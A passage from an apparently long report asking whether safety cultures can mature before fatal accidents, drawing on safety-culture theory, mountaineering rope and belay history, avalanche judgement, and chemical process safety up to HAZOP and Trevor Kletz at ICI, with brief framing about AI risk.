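# Can safety cultures mature before a field experiences fatal consequences?

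## What a mature safety culture is, and how history can test the question

Safety culture is the set of shared practices and attitudes that determines how much attention an organization or a whole field gives to hazards when goals such as output, cost or speed compete for it. Many people who work with dangerous technology believe a field develops this culture only after its failures have killed people. According to AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958*, it is common knowledge in aviation that regulations are written in blood and that people usually die before a rule is made. Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety* reports that critics of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), call it the "tombstone agency" because it changes things only after a death, and usually only after many.

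Bureaucracy is one reason a safety culture might not mature before people die. In *Harsh Truth*, Voss (2012), then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, argued that regulation could not advance US aviation safety "without further loss of life". Since the 1980s, presidents had required a cost-benefit study for every safety rule. In aviation, the benefit was largely the deaths a rule would prevent, estimated from past crashes. Each projected life saved counted as about $6.4 million, so a rule costing $640 million had to save about a hundred people. No major US airline had had an accident in over a decade, so regulators had few recent deaths on which to base an estimate. But Voss's argument was about compulsory rules, and he credited airlines' voluntary programs, such as routine monitoring of flight data, with great success in reducing accidents. Good safety practice may therefore be able to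 develop without deaths, even if regulation cannot.

The airline industry can survive its crashes and learn from them, but some people in artificial intelligence doubt that their field will have that chance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the broadcaster NDTV that the chief executive of an AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell as saying the executive feared that governments would otherwise not intervene and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. The remark is secondhand and its source is unnamed, so it is evidence only that the belief has reached the top of the industry. In remarks carried by Fortune (2026), Russell accused governments of letting private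 companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". If he is right about the stakes, a field that learns only from its worst failures could have one that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

### Where the term came from

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of the fourth reactor during a test of a turbine generator, and explosions destroyed its core. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died. That August, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought experts to Vienna to hear the Soviet account. The IAEA's safety advisory group concluded in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) that plants must supplement formal procedures by creating and maintaining a "nuclear safety culture".

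The group expanded on the idea in 1988, when it wrote of the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work affects plant safety, but the meaning of the term remained open to interpretation. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group formally defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which establish that, as an overriding priority, nuclear plant safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their ...". This depends both on managers, who provide policy, money, training, audits and clear lines of responsibility, and on how staff respond. A crew that follows good procedures mechanically falls short of the definition, since the group also wanted alertness, judgment and a questioning attitude. The group expected everyone in the industry to answer "But this is what we do already", so it appended a long list of questions that organizations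 could use to examine themselves.

Nobody can see an attitude, so the group proposed using those questions to look for tangible signs of one, and a historian has to look for such signs too. The 1991 definition did not settle what the term meant in other industries. *Safety Systems and Cultures* (2014), a National Research Council review meant for university chemistry laboratories, found no uniform definition in the literature, though the competing lists of attributes had more in common than not. Virtually all of them stressed the commitment of managers, and most stressed everyone's freedom to report a hazard and be heard.

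In this report, which compares fields as different as mountaineering and nuclear power, a mature safety culture is one whose members look for hazards, report and study failures, and change their practice without waiting for a serious accident.

### What maturity looks like

James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, broke the idea into parts. Reason was a British psychologist who studied human error, and he held that managers could build a safety culture piece by piece, as they would any other set of working practices. The result he wanted was an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know its current hazards, human and organizational as well as technical. Four other things produce it:

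- a reporting culture, in which staff report their own errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late correction);
- a just culture, in which they can do so without punishment for honest mistakes, while knowing that sabotage or recklessness will bring sanctions;
- a flexible culture, in which control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency and returns to the normal hierarchy afterward;
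- a learning culture, in which managers draw the right conclusions from all this information and carry out major reforms when they need to.

Aviation shows how the parts depend on one another. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes the names from the reports. The FAA waives the penalty if the pilot files within ten days and has had a clean record for the previous five years, and if the event involved no crime or accident. NASA received over 30,000 reports in 1995. British Airways made a similar promise to its crews. Its filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason took this as a sign that the formula works. The results are encouraging, but one airline's figures cannot separate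 the effect of reporting from that of other changes in those years.

The same caution applies to Reason's comparison of airlines. In 1995 the risk to a passenger varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, from about 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, even though they flew much the same aircraft with crews trained to very similar standards. Reason thought differences in safety culture explained most of the gap. He acknowledged that national and company resources also played a part, but the comparison does not show how large that part was.

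Reason's list describes an organization whose safety culture is already mature. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations by how they handle unwelcome information: pathological ones hide it, bureaucratic ones may ignore it, and generative ones look for it. In *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, Hudson used his experience of the oil industry to expand this into five ascending levels: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative.

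Suppose an operator at a chemical plant notices a sticking relief valve. In a pathological organization, her manager punishes her for reporting it. In a reactive one, managers leave the valve alone until it fails and hurts someone, then rush to replace it. In a calculative one, a clerk enters the valve in a risk register, scores it and schedules the repair, but nobody asks why it stuck. In a proactive one, engineers check every other valve of that type before one fails. In a generative one, the operator has been trained to spot and report such problems and can halt the process herself. The designers hear about the valve the same day because everyone regards telling them as part of the job. This top rung is close to what researchers call a high-reliability organization, one that runs a hazardous system for long periods with very few serious failures.

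A safety culture becomes mature when it reaches the proactive stage. The common belief that safety rules are written in blood describes the reactive stage, and the dispute is over whether people in a field must die before its safety culture can move beyond that stage.

Hudson's work gives some support to the view that safety cultures mature only after fatal accidents. He argued that an organization cannot go straight from reactive to proactive, because a proactive culture includes the systems that a calculative one builds, and that it probably cannot jump from pathological to calculative either. Every organization would therefore pass through a stage of acting only after something has gone wrong, though not necessarily something fatal. Hudson also wrote that legislation usually drives the early steps but that organizations can drive themselves. Shell, the company he knew best, found it hard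 to fit a safety management system to its existing businesses and easy to build one into a new venture from the first day, which suggests that newcomers can adopt early what others developed slowly. His evidence comes mostly from one industry, so his stages are better used to describe safety cultures than to predict how they must develop.

### Three claims and a test

"Safety rules are written in blood" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

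The boldest claim is that no field develops a mature safety culture until its failures have killed someone. One clear counterexample would refute this: a field whose work could plausibly kill, but whose practitioners adopted mature practices before it had killed anyone. A field that had already suffered deaths but reformed for some other reason would weaken the claim but not refute it, because the earlier deaths might have contributed to the reform.

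A separate claim is that deaths are sufficient, meaning that a bad enough accident will bring reform. It would be false if people in some fields went on dying for decades while practice stayed the same, or if reforms lapsed once the shock wore off. Reason accepted that a disaster can produce dramatic conversions to the cause of safety, but observed that these are all too often short-lived. The AI executive's hope for a Chernobyl depends on this claim as much as on the one about necessity, because if deaths are necessary but not sufficient, a disaster could happen without leading to reform.

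The mildest claim is that a fatal accident makes reform faster or more thorough, but that near misses, deliberate study of hazards, or lessons borrowed from another field can have the same effect. Reason's view fits this claim. He thought that in the absence of bad outcomes, the best and perhaps the only way to stay wary is to collect data on incidents and near misses and check the system regularly. The claim would fail if fields with plenty of such data ignored it until somebody died, or if reforms that didn't follow a death always decayed sooner. It would also fail if reforms after deaths were no faster or more thorough than others. No single case will settle the claim, because it is about degree.

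Mountaineering, chemical engineering, genetic engineering, nuclear power, anesthesiology and software can serve as test cases. The relevant facts for each are when failures first killed people, when mature practices appeared, what prompted people to adopt them, and whether the practices lasted.

The dates of deaths and reforms are the easiest evidence to establish but can be the least informative. In a field where people die every year, every reform follows a death, whether or not a death prompted it. Evidence of what prompted a reform is therefore more useful than the order of events, and the best such evidence is what the reformers wrote at the time about their reasons. Death rates also help. If deaths ran at a steady rate for a century and practice then changed within ten years, something other than the deaths probably explains the timing. Hudson warned that success can keep a reform from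 lasting, because managers see the accident figures improve, conclude that they have solved the problem, and drop the measures that solved it.

### Where the test can mislead

Accidents leave more evidence than successful prevention does. A crash produces wreckage, an inquiry and often a rule that people can trace back to it, whereas an averted crash may produce only a line in a maintenance log. Hudson correctly noted that people could typically trace the oil industry's older equipment and procedural requirements to specific accidents. But a list of such rules would be long even if most safe practice had developed in some other way, so the list is weaker evidence than it seems that accidents are the main source. The cost-benefit formula that Voss complained of writes the same bias into law, because once airlines have successfully controlled a danger, there are no deaths to justify controlling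 it.

The opposite mistake is to credit a field, such as librarianship, for having no deaths when it never had the means to cause any. A field without deaths counts as evidence only if we have independent reason to think its work could have killed people, such as a near miss, a physical analysis of the hazard, or deaths from the same hazard elsewhere. Sometimes nobody can tell, even decades later, whether the precautions worked or there was never any danger.

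Safety rules can exist without a safety culture, and Chernobyl is the standard example. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reassessed the disaster using new information, found that many requirements of a safety culture seemed to have existed in Soviet regulations but were not enforced. Earlier warnings, including a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad and a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl itself, led at most to very limited changes. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant discovered that the emergency rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power, and no one corrected the fault. Judged by its regulations alone, the Soviet industry could have passed for a calculative organization. Hudson recalled a similar problem elsewhere with early safety cases, documents in which a company sets out how it controls its hazards, which mostly sat unused.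 A regulation with a known date is therefore weak evidence of maturity. Stronger evidence comes from what people did, such as the reports they filed, the work they stopped and the money they spent.

The 1992 review also shows that the first account of an accident can be wrong. In 1986 the group had largely accepted the Soviet version, which put nearly all the blame on the operators. One charge was that they had broken a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power. Six years later the group found that no such rule had existed at the time, though it thought there should have been one, and it moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. It still judged several of the operators' actions harshly. The deaths had drawn attention to reactor safety, but for six years some of that attention went to the operators when it should have gone to the design.

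Finally, the meaning of "before the first death" depends on what counts as part of the field. The IAEA's advisers listed three earlier reactor accidents in which power had run out of control. In one of them, in the early 1960s, an operator withdrew a control rod too far at SL-1, an experimental American reactor, which destroyed the reactor and killed the three men on duty. The industry's great reform, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, came without a fatal reactor accident if one counts only commercial power stations in the West, but not if one counts every reactor. Either boundary is defensible, but it is not defensible to choose between them after seeing which one gives the preferred answer. Where the verdict changes with the boundary, the honest course is to give both verdicts.

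## Mountaineering: accident reports and rope tests after decades of deaths

In 1864 a committee of the Alpine Club, a London society that included many leading British climbers, looked for the strongest rope light enough to carry up a mountain. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Ropes, Axes, and Alpenstocks* describes nearly a hundred experiments. The committee bought ropes from the best London makers, tied on a weight of 12 stone (168 pounds, about the weight of a light man with his equipment) and dropped it five feet. Only four ropes held. All the plaited ropes broke, which startled some committee members, who had been climbing on them with complete confidence. Three of the four ropes that held also withstood 14 stone falling eight feet, but not if they had a knot in them.

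The committee tested ropes under a sudden jerk because "some lamentable accidents" had shown the danger, so even these early tests came after accidents. The committee declined to say when climbers should use a rope.

### The Matterhorn

On 14 July 1865, a year after the committee reported, seven men made the first ascent of the Matterhorn, above Zermatt in Switzerland. On the way down, Douglas Hadow, the least experienced of them, slipped and knocked over the guide Michel Croz, who had been placing Hadow's feet for him. The two pulled Charles Hudson and then Lord Francis Douglas down with them. The next man on the rope, the guide Peter Taugwalder, had time to grip a large rock. The rope snapped between him and Lord Francis, and the four men below fell nearly 4,000 feet, according to *Scrambles amongst the Alps* by Whymper, one of the survivors.

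The party in the 1865 Matterhorn accident had better rope than the one that broke. Edwards (1933), in *The Ropes in the Matterhorn Accident of 1865*, worked out that Whymper had brought about 600 feet of three kinds: the Alpine Club's Manila rope, a stouter rope, and old sash-line that he meant to cut up and leave tied to rocks. While Whymper was more than a hundred feet away sketching the summit, Croz tied the first four men together with the Manila, and Taugwalder then tied himself to Douglas with sash-line. Taugwalder later told the official inquiry that the good rope had been too short to reach him. Edwards calculated that about 22 feet of the 100-foot Manila should have been left over, which was enough, though Croz may have wound some of it around his own body.

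A stronger rope might not have saved anyone. Taugwalder testified that the weight of the falling men could have broken a much stronger one, and the Alpine Club's tests give his claim some support, since no portable rope had held even a single 14-stone weight falling ten feet. But nobody had checked which rope joined the party, and later climbers could have corrected that.

Instead they argued about who was to blame. A rumor spread that Taugwalder had cut the rope. Whymper denied it and gave the inquiry questions meant to let Taugwalder clear himself, but he never received the answers. The inquiry's report did not appear in the *Alpine Journal* until 55 years after the accident. Lunn (1946) was still weighing whether Whymper or Hudson was more responsible for how Taugwalder had arranged the ropes.

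A few years after the Matterhorn accident, Leslie Stephen, one of the most admired climbers of the day, wrote in *The Dangers of Mountaineering* that every accident so far could be traced to "some assignable piece of rashness". This view was typical of the period. He attributed the Matterhorn accident to Hadow's inexperience and perhaps to a shortage of guides. He may well have been right about Hadow, but a climber who doesn't think himself rash has nothing to learn from an explanation that blames rashness.

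### Why so little changed

The deaths shocked the British public. *After the Matterhorn* (Porter, 1957) describes a press united in condemning the sport and a drop in recruits to the Alpine Club. One climber of the next generation remembered "a sort of palsy" among the English. The shock did not last. By 1880 climbers had made 132 ascents by the ridge on which the four had died, and the club's membership had grown from 290 in 1865 to 432 by the end of 1879. When eleven people died together on Mont Blanc in 1870, the public was distracted by the Franco-Prussian War and hardly noticed. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Tragic Story of the First Ascent of the Matterhorn* quotes the writer Fergus Fleming as saying that deaths in the Alps were relatively rare until 1865 and commonplace afterward.

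Equipment remained primitive. Many climbers regarded crampons, the spiked frames that grip ice, as an invention of the devil. One clergyman wrote in an 1870 book about climbing without guides that he used the same rope for several seasons, "though it certainly becomes weaker". The Matterhorn accident seems to have made people climb less for some years, but there is little sign that it made them climb more safely. This suggests that a bad accident is not enough by itself to bring reform.

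Part of the reason is that the Alpine Club could recommend a rope but could not make anyone buy it, and no employer or regulator enforced its recommendations.

Climbers also had reason to doubt that ropes would stop a serious fall. Stephen thought that if one of three men fell on a steep slope of bare ice, the other two would have little chance of holding him. He had seen a guide jerked from his footing. He still wanted everyone roped on difficult ground, partly because climbers who would all die together would be slower to take foolish risks. If a guide refused to tie himself to a client for fear of being dragged off, Stephen advised abandoning the climb.

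The lead climber was in the most danger. His rope trailed below him, so if he fell, he dropped past his partner before the rope could catch him. Climbers responded with a rule that the leader must never fall. As long as they believed in the rule, they had little reason to study what happened when a leader fell.

### Leonard, Wexler and the physics of a fall

Members of the Sierra Club, the Californian outdoor society, were the first to study it. In the early 1930s one of them asked Robert Underhill, who had learned to climb in Europe, to teach members and develop safer methods, according to Vertical Archaeology's *Early Sierra Club Rock Climbing Section Guidelines* (2016). The club formed a rock climbing section in November 1932 with Richard Leonard as chairman. Its members worked on belaying, in which one climber manages the rope to hold a falling partner. They focused on the dynamic belay,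 in which the belayer lets some rope slide under control so that friction slows the fall gradually.

During the Second World War Leonard, by then an army major, met Arnold Wexler, an engineer who was testing climbing ropes for the military at the US National Bureau of Standards. The American Alpine Club's *Arnold Wexler, 1918-1997* (1998) credits the two with inventing the dynamic belay, but Wexler credited the Sierra Club. He and Leonard added a mathematical analysis of the forces, which they first published in 1946. *The Theory of Belaying* (Wexler, 1950) set out the analysis in full.

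A belay has to absorb the energy of the falling climber. Suppose a climber of weight W falls a distance H before the rope comes tight, and the rope, of length L, is fixed at the other end. The rope stretches by a further distance x until its tension peaks at P. If it behaves like a spring, it absorbs energy of ½Px, which must equal the energy of the fall, W(H + x). The tension also depends on stiffness: P = kx/L, where k is a constant for the type of rope. Solving the two equations gives

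P = W + W√(1 + 2kH/WL)

For a given climber's weight and type of rope, the peak tension depends only on H/L, the length of the fall divided by the length of rope paid out, which climbers call the fall factor. A longer fall releases more energy, but the peak tension is the same if there is proportionally more rope to absorb it.

If a 150-pound leader slips 10 feet above his partner, he drops 10 feet to his partner's level and another 10 feet below it. He falls 20 feet on 10 feet of rope, so the fall factor is 2, the worst possible. Wexler's formula gives a tension of about 3,830 pounds on the half-inch Manila rope of the time. If the leader instead hammers in a piton, a metal spike with an eye, at 10 feet, clips the rope to it and climbs another 10 feet before slipping, he again falls 20 feet, but on 20 feet of rope. The fall factor is then 1 and the tension about 2,750 pounds.

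A knotted Manila rope broke at about 1,400 pounds, so both falls would have killed him. Wexler calculated that a Manila rope fixed at one end would fail at a fall factor of only 0.24, and that in the worst fall a 35-pound weight would break it. Nylon, which stretches more, did better, but a 132-pound weight would break that too. He checked the theory by dropping a 147-pound concrete dummy on knotted Manila ropes. They held consistently only when the dummy fell no more than a quarter of the rope's length.

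Letting the rope slide reduces the tension. If a climber of weight W falls a distance H before the rope tightens, and the rope then slides a distance s under tension P, friction absorbs Ps and the energy of the fall is W(H + s), ignoring the rope's stretch. To limit the tension to four times the climber's weight, which Wexler thought people and equipment could bear, s has to be a third of H. A leader with 60 feet of rope should therefore stop 36 feet above his partner, where he could fall 72 feet, and leave 24 feet for the belay. Leaders commonly used all 60, which left their partners no rope to let slide. In one trial, Wexler deliberately used rotten old sisal rope, which broke after a five-foot drop when its end was fixed, but stopped the dummy from the same height and then from greater ones when a belayer let it slide.

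Wexler concluded that a leader's fall no longer had to be fatal. He encouraged climbers near Washington to practice on a 150-pound dummy called Oscar, and the old rule against falling began to lose influence.

Wexler wrote that bad belaying had often snapped ropes "with tragic consequences", so deaths were part of his motive, but they don't explain why he did the work when he did. Climbers had been dying in falls for most of a century, whereas nylon rope, wartime money for testing and an engineer who climbed were all new. The Alpine Club had asked in 1864 which rope was strongest, and Wexler showed that how the belayer handled the rope could matter more than its strength.

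### Rope standards and accident reports

The UIAA, the international federation of climbing clubs, says it has developed safety standards since the early 1960s (UIAA, 2025). Its rope test imitates a nearly worst-case fall. In *Climbing Ropes*, Microys (1977) described a laboratory dropping an 80-kilogram weight at a fall factor of 1.79. The rope had to survive three drops and keep the force of the first below about 12 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a small car. Ropes must now survive at least five drops, according to Devils Lake Climbing Guides' *Climbing Ropes*.

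The UIAA's *Dynamic Ropes* (2025) requires manufacturers applying for the federation's label to supply a report from an approved laboratory. The European standard for ropes developed from the UIAA standard.

Climbing clubs also began collecting data on failures. In the late 1960s, members of the German Alpine Club set up a safety group and elected Pit Schubert, a mechanical engineer, to lead it. Schubert gathered cases of broken ropes and their causes, and the club recorded 53 between 1969 and 2018, or about one a year (UIAA, 2025). Aspiring, an equipment maker with a commercial interest in the claim, states that no certified rope has ever been known to break except over a sharp edge. The German figures also suggest that rope failure has become rare.

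The standard does not cover every danger. Microys reported a manufacturer's finding that new ropes held three or four test falls when dry but one or none when soaked. Much of this knowledge spread slowly, through volunteers. The American Alpine Club's *Equipment Testing* (1967) reported that bad weather had stopped the club's Oregon members from finishing their tests, and passed on British results a member had sent in.

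The American club's most important contribution was its yearly collection of accident reports, published since 1948. A typical report describes the party, the route, the conditions and the accident, then analyzes what the climbers could have done differently. Tables at the back sort the accidents by immediate cause, such as a slip on rock, and by contributing cause, such as climbing without a rope or attempting something too hard. Readers can learn how belays fail without having seen it happen. Many of the accidents are not fatal, so climbers can also learn from survivors.

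In James Reason's terms, mountaineering has a reporting culture and a learning culture, but no management. The weakness of this system is that it depends on people volunteering their mistakes. A UIAA working group has found 13 national accident databases. When the group presented its work in 2025, someone asked why some databases thrive while others are little used.

### Why avalanche terrain teaches badly

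A belayer who drops a practice dummy learns at once that he has made a mistake, but a skier who crosses a dangerous snow slope usually learns nothing, because most of the time the slope doesn't slide. If a slope has one chance in a thousand of avalanching on each crossing, someone who crosses it a hundred times has about a 90 percent chance of never being caught, and may come to believe that he is good at judging snow. Psychologists have since studied the same error in experiments on near misses.

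Stephen understood this by about 1871. He imagined a novice who climbs a famous peak, finds that he can walk beside its cliffs without feeling giddy, and crosses a level snowfield on the way home. Looking back, he sees a pretty puff of white drifting down the mountain. It is an avalanche that would have killed him a few minutes earlier, but he goes home and announces that the Alps are not dangerous.

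Ian McCammon, an American avalanche researcher, looked for such errors in the records of 715 recreational avalanche accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003, and published his analysis in 2004. Most of the victims had gone ahead despite obvious warning signs. He compared the hazards that different parties had accepted and proposed that they relied on mental shortcuts that work well in daily life, such as trusting a familiar place, following a confident leader or sticking to a plan. Parties with advanced avalanche training accepted more hazard on slopes they knew, and this familiarity seemed to cancel much of the benefit of their training.

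McCammon's shortcuts became a standard part of avalanche courses, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests because he studied only parties that had accidents. If most trips go to familiar slopes, most accidents will happen there even if familiarity does no harm. Jerry Johnson and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, pointing out that researchers would need to know how often the same shortcuts were present on trips that ended safely. McCammon's comparisons between groups of victims partly address the objection, since they don't rest on raw counts, but they can't show how much a given shortcut raises the risk. The argument that survival misleads people in avalanche terrain rests on how seldom bad decisions lead to avalanches, not on his study.

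### Connaught Creek and the limits of voluntary reform

On 1 February 2003, an avalanche in the Connaught Creek valley, in Canada's Glacier National Park, buried a group from an Alberta school on a ski trip. Seven students died, most of them fifteen years old. Parks Canada, which runs the national parks, commissioned a review and then changed its rules. Its staff rated backcountry terrain as simple, challenging or complex by its exposure to avalanches. Groups of minors traveling without their parents now need a certified guide to enter challenging terrain in winter, and may not enter complex terrain at all.

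In this case, deaths did quickly prompt a reform. Two conditions helped that climbing usually lacks. An authority controlled access to the land, and the victims were children in a school's care, so nobody could argue that they had chosen the risk themselves. The rule also doesn't depend on good judgment on the day, because where a school may go is decided beforehand.

Adults who climb for pleasure mostly bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and this has partly taken the place of regulation. Climbers want ropes that don't break, so manufacturers had a reason to seek the UIAA label. Self-interest works less well when climbers can't see that they are doing anything wrong. The American Alpine Club reports that the United States still has no single national standard for belaying, and it takes the continuing rate of belay accidents as a sign of how much practice varies. Growth has made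 agreement harder. *Continental Divide*, a history of American mountaineering, describes how climbing became a mass activity in the years after 1963 and lost much of its cohesion as a community.

Climbers do not bear all the risk themselves. Stephen worried about guides who left behind wives and families when they died on other people's holidays, and a careless belayer endangers his partner more than himself.

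It is hard to establish whether mountaineering as a whole has become safer, because countries count deaths more carefully than they count climbers or hours spent on mountains. Stephen was sure that climbing killed more people than hunting did, although fewer people climbed, but he admitted that he had no statistics. Avalanches have killed somewhere between 25 and 30 people in an average American winter since the mid-1990s, while the number of people traveling in the backcountry has grown greatly. The risk per trip has therefore probably fallen, though better forecasts, better rescue equipment and a larger share of people on easy ground could each explain part of the decline. Ropes are the clearest success, because the German records count rope failures directly.

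## Chemical engineering: hazard studies in the 1960s, disasters from 1974

In 1802 Éleuthère Irénée du Pont began building gunpowder mills on the Brandywine, a river in Delaware. The owner of a dangerous factory can usually live somewhere else, but du Pont's plans called for a director's house with a view of the whole plant, and he and his wife raised seven children in it. Like a climber, he was exposed to the consequences of his own mistakes. The company he founded, DuPont, later became a leading chemical manufacturer, and it can fairly claim to have taken safety seriously before it had killed anyone.

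### DuPont's powder mills

Du Pont had trained in France under the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who had headed the royal powder works, so he knew how dangerous gunpowder was. His original plans, which Klein quotes in *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont*, spread the buildings out and isolated the graining mill, where men worked close to finished powder. The mills had thick granite walls on three sides, with a light roof and an open fourth side to let an explosion escape toward the river. No employee could enter a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had run it himself. The company had official safety rules by 1811. *Gunpowder Industry*, in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, describes boots held together with wooden pegs, leather covers for the horses' hooves, and a notice of New Year's Day 1811 that banned "all kind of play or disorderly fun".

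The first deaths came in 1815, when an explosion killed nine people. On 19 March 1818 a much larger one killed 34, still the most in any process accident in the company's history.

Du Pont's daughter Eleuthera was eleven at the time of the 1818 explosion and wrote an account of it more than forty years later. William du Pont reprints it in *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills*. She wrote that a workman heard a strange noise in the machinery of the glazing mill and stopped it. The superintendent, who drank, accused him of laziness and ordered him to start it again. The man obeyed, but said he would tell Mr. du Pont, who was away. Soon afterward the mill exploded, and explosions spread from building to building, finally reaching the main powder store and setting it off. The story is secondhand and flatters the family, since it blames an employee and implies that the owner would have listened.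 If it is true, a worker who noticed a hazard could not keep a machine stopped against his superior's orders, despite the mills' strict rules.

Du Pont dismissed the superintendent and rebuilt. Two years later another mill exploded, but the blast did not spread and nobody was hurt. A company letter called this a "fair experiment" and noted that all the mills now followed the same safe design. The spacing, thick walls, rules and owner's presence were in place before the deaths, but the mills did not consistently use a design that kept one explosion from causing another until afterward.

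DuPont's example shows that a new company can adopt precautions against a danger that has killed other companies' workers. It does not refute the claim that deaths must come first, because powder mills elsewhere had been blowing up for centuries. The precautions were also not enough. The Hagley Museum, which occupies the site, counted 288 explosions there between 1804 and 1921, 60 of them fatal, with 228 people killed. The owners shared the danger but still made mistakes. In 1857 Alexis du Pont, a son of the founder, was helping to move an old mixing box when it struck a stone wall and caught fire. The fire reached powder sweepings left in the building, and the explosions killed him and five others.

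DuPont set up safety commissions in 1911, and Klein reports that its death rate fell from 5.66 per million working hours in 1910 to 0.09 by 1931. Yet Klein, who worked for the company, dates its modern approach to process safety from a 1965 accident at its works in Louisville, Kentucky, which killed 12 people and injured 61. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial plant, as distinct from falls, cuts and other personal injuries. DuPont had worked on safety for more than 160 years before the Louisville deaths prompted management to have every site search systematically for ways it could have a catastrophe. Management also introduced yearly reviews to check whether changes to a plant had created new hazards.

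### How ICI came to study a plant before building it

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company, had begun such a search a little earlier, and not because of an accident. Ken Gee, a production manager, was responsible for a new plant to make phenol, a raw material for plastics. ICI already used a technique called critical examination, in which managers questioned every part of a decision by asking what they were doing, why, and how else they could do it. Flavell-While recounts in *Trevor Kletz* that Gee applied it to the phenol plant's design. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months. They found many hazards and operating problems that nobody had foreseen. Accounts date the work to 1963 or 1964.

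The method became known as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, and operability was an important part of its purpose. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, describes how chemical companies were rapidly building bigger plants in the early 1960s and struggling to make them work. One ICI plant took about three years to reach full capacity. The company abandoned another in 1967 or 1968, within six months of starting it up. These failures were expensive but recoverable, and they gave engineers a commercial reason to examine designs more closely. In 1968 two ICI engineers, Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, led a trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant.

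HAZOP therefore began as design review. But fires at ICI killed several workers between the phenol study and the 1968 trial, and those deaths helped turn a promising technique into regular practice.

### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP team usually includes people who design, run and maintain the plant, with a leader to guide the discussion and someone to record it. The team divides the drawings into small sections and, for each one in turn, writes down the intention, meaning what the section should do when everything works. It then combines a quantity such as flow, temperature or pressure with a series of guide words to produce possible departures from the intention. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* defines seven guide words, which apply to a pipe carrying cooling water as follows.

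| Guide word | Meaning | Example for the cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intention fails completely | No water flows |
| Less | A smaller quantity | Too little water flows |
| More | A larger quantity | Too much water flows |
| Part of | Something is missing | The water lacks its rust inhibitor |
| As well as | Something is added | Silt comes in with the water |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Water runs back toward the pump |
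| Other than | Something else happens entirely | Air fills the pipe |

For every departure that could really happen, the team lists the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look inadequate, it recommends a change and names someone to deal with it. Then it moves on to the next guide word, the next quantity and eventually the next section.

Suppose the pipe feeds a jacket around a reactor. Operators slowly add one chemical to another in the reactor, and the reaction gives off heat. The intention is that a pump sends 10 cubic meters of water an hour through the jacket at 15°C.

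The team begins with "no flow". The pump could fail, someone could leave a valve closed, or dirt could block a strainer. Without cooling, the reactor would heat up, the reaction would speed up and the vessel could burst. The designers have included an alarm that sounds if the water leaving the jacket gets too hot. But a maintenance engineer points out that if the water stops moving, the sensor in the outlet pipe will sit in cool, stagnant water while the reactor overheats. The team recommends a thermometer inside the reactor and a valve that automatically cuts off the chemical feed when the water stops.

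"More flow" can be dangerous because extra cooling can make the reactor too cold. The reaction can then stall while the operators go on adding chemical. The unreacted material builds up and, when the vessel warms again, reacts all at once, producing heat faster than the water can remove it. The team recommends a second automatic cutoff for low temperature. C&I reports that chemical companies recognized in the 1970s that this kind of accumulation was a major cause of accidents in plants that work in batches.

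Members of a HAZOP team need to know how the plant works and be willing to take odd-sounding questions seriously, but they don't need to have seen a reactor burst. HAZOP is relevant to whether safety cultures can mature before people die because it gives engineers an orderly way to learn from accidents that have not yet happened.

A hazard study can also find a hazard decades before that hazard contributes to a disaster. In 1984 a HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform considered what would happen if a large rush of gas entered the degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling fluid. The team realized that the gas could blow out the liquid that sealed the vessel, so the designers made the seal deeper. In 2010, according to Crawley, gas blew out the seal of a standard degasser on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and escaped into the drilling area. Eleven people died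 in the disaster. Crawley thinks the changes made on Clyde could have reduced the damage.

The quality of a HAZOP depends on the people doing it. Crawley writes that by the 1980s some companies saw the study as necessary but did not feel the same about finishing it, writing it up and acting on the findings. Leaders with a few days' experience bored the team by reading out the guide words one after another, including combinations that made no sense. On Hudson's ladder, a company like that is calculative, because it has the system but its staff have stopped looking for hazards.

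### Trevor Kletz and the fires at ICI

From 1968, Trevor Kletz's job was to get people to use HAZOP, which he is sometimes wrongly credited with inventing. He was a chemist who had spent 16 years in production at ICI, mostly running plants, and he later admitted that he had been too busy with the existing plants to take much interest in the phenol study.

Serious fires killed workers in Gee's division of ICI in 1965, 1966 and 1967. Kletz (2006) wrote in *How We Changed the Safety Culture* that until then the company had left safety to elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects. After the third fire, Gee, by then production director, persuaded the division's board to appoint an adviser with technical experience. Kletz started the job on 1 January 1968 and stayed until 1982.

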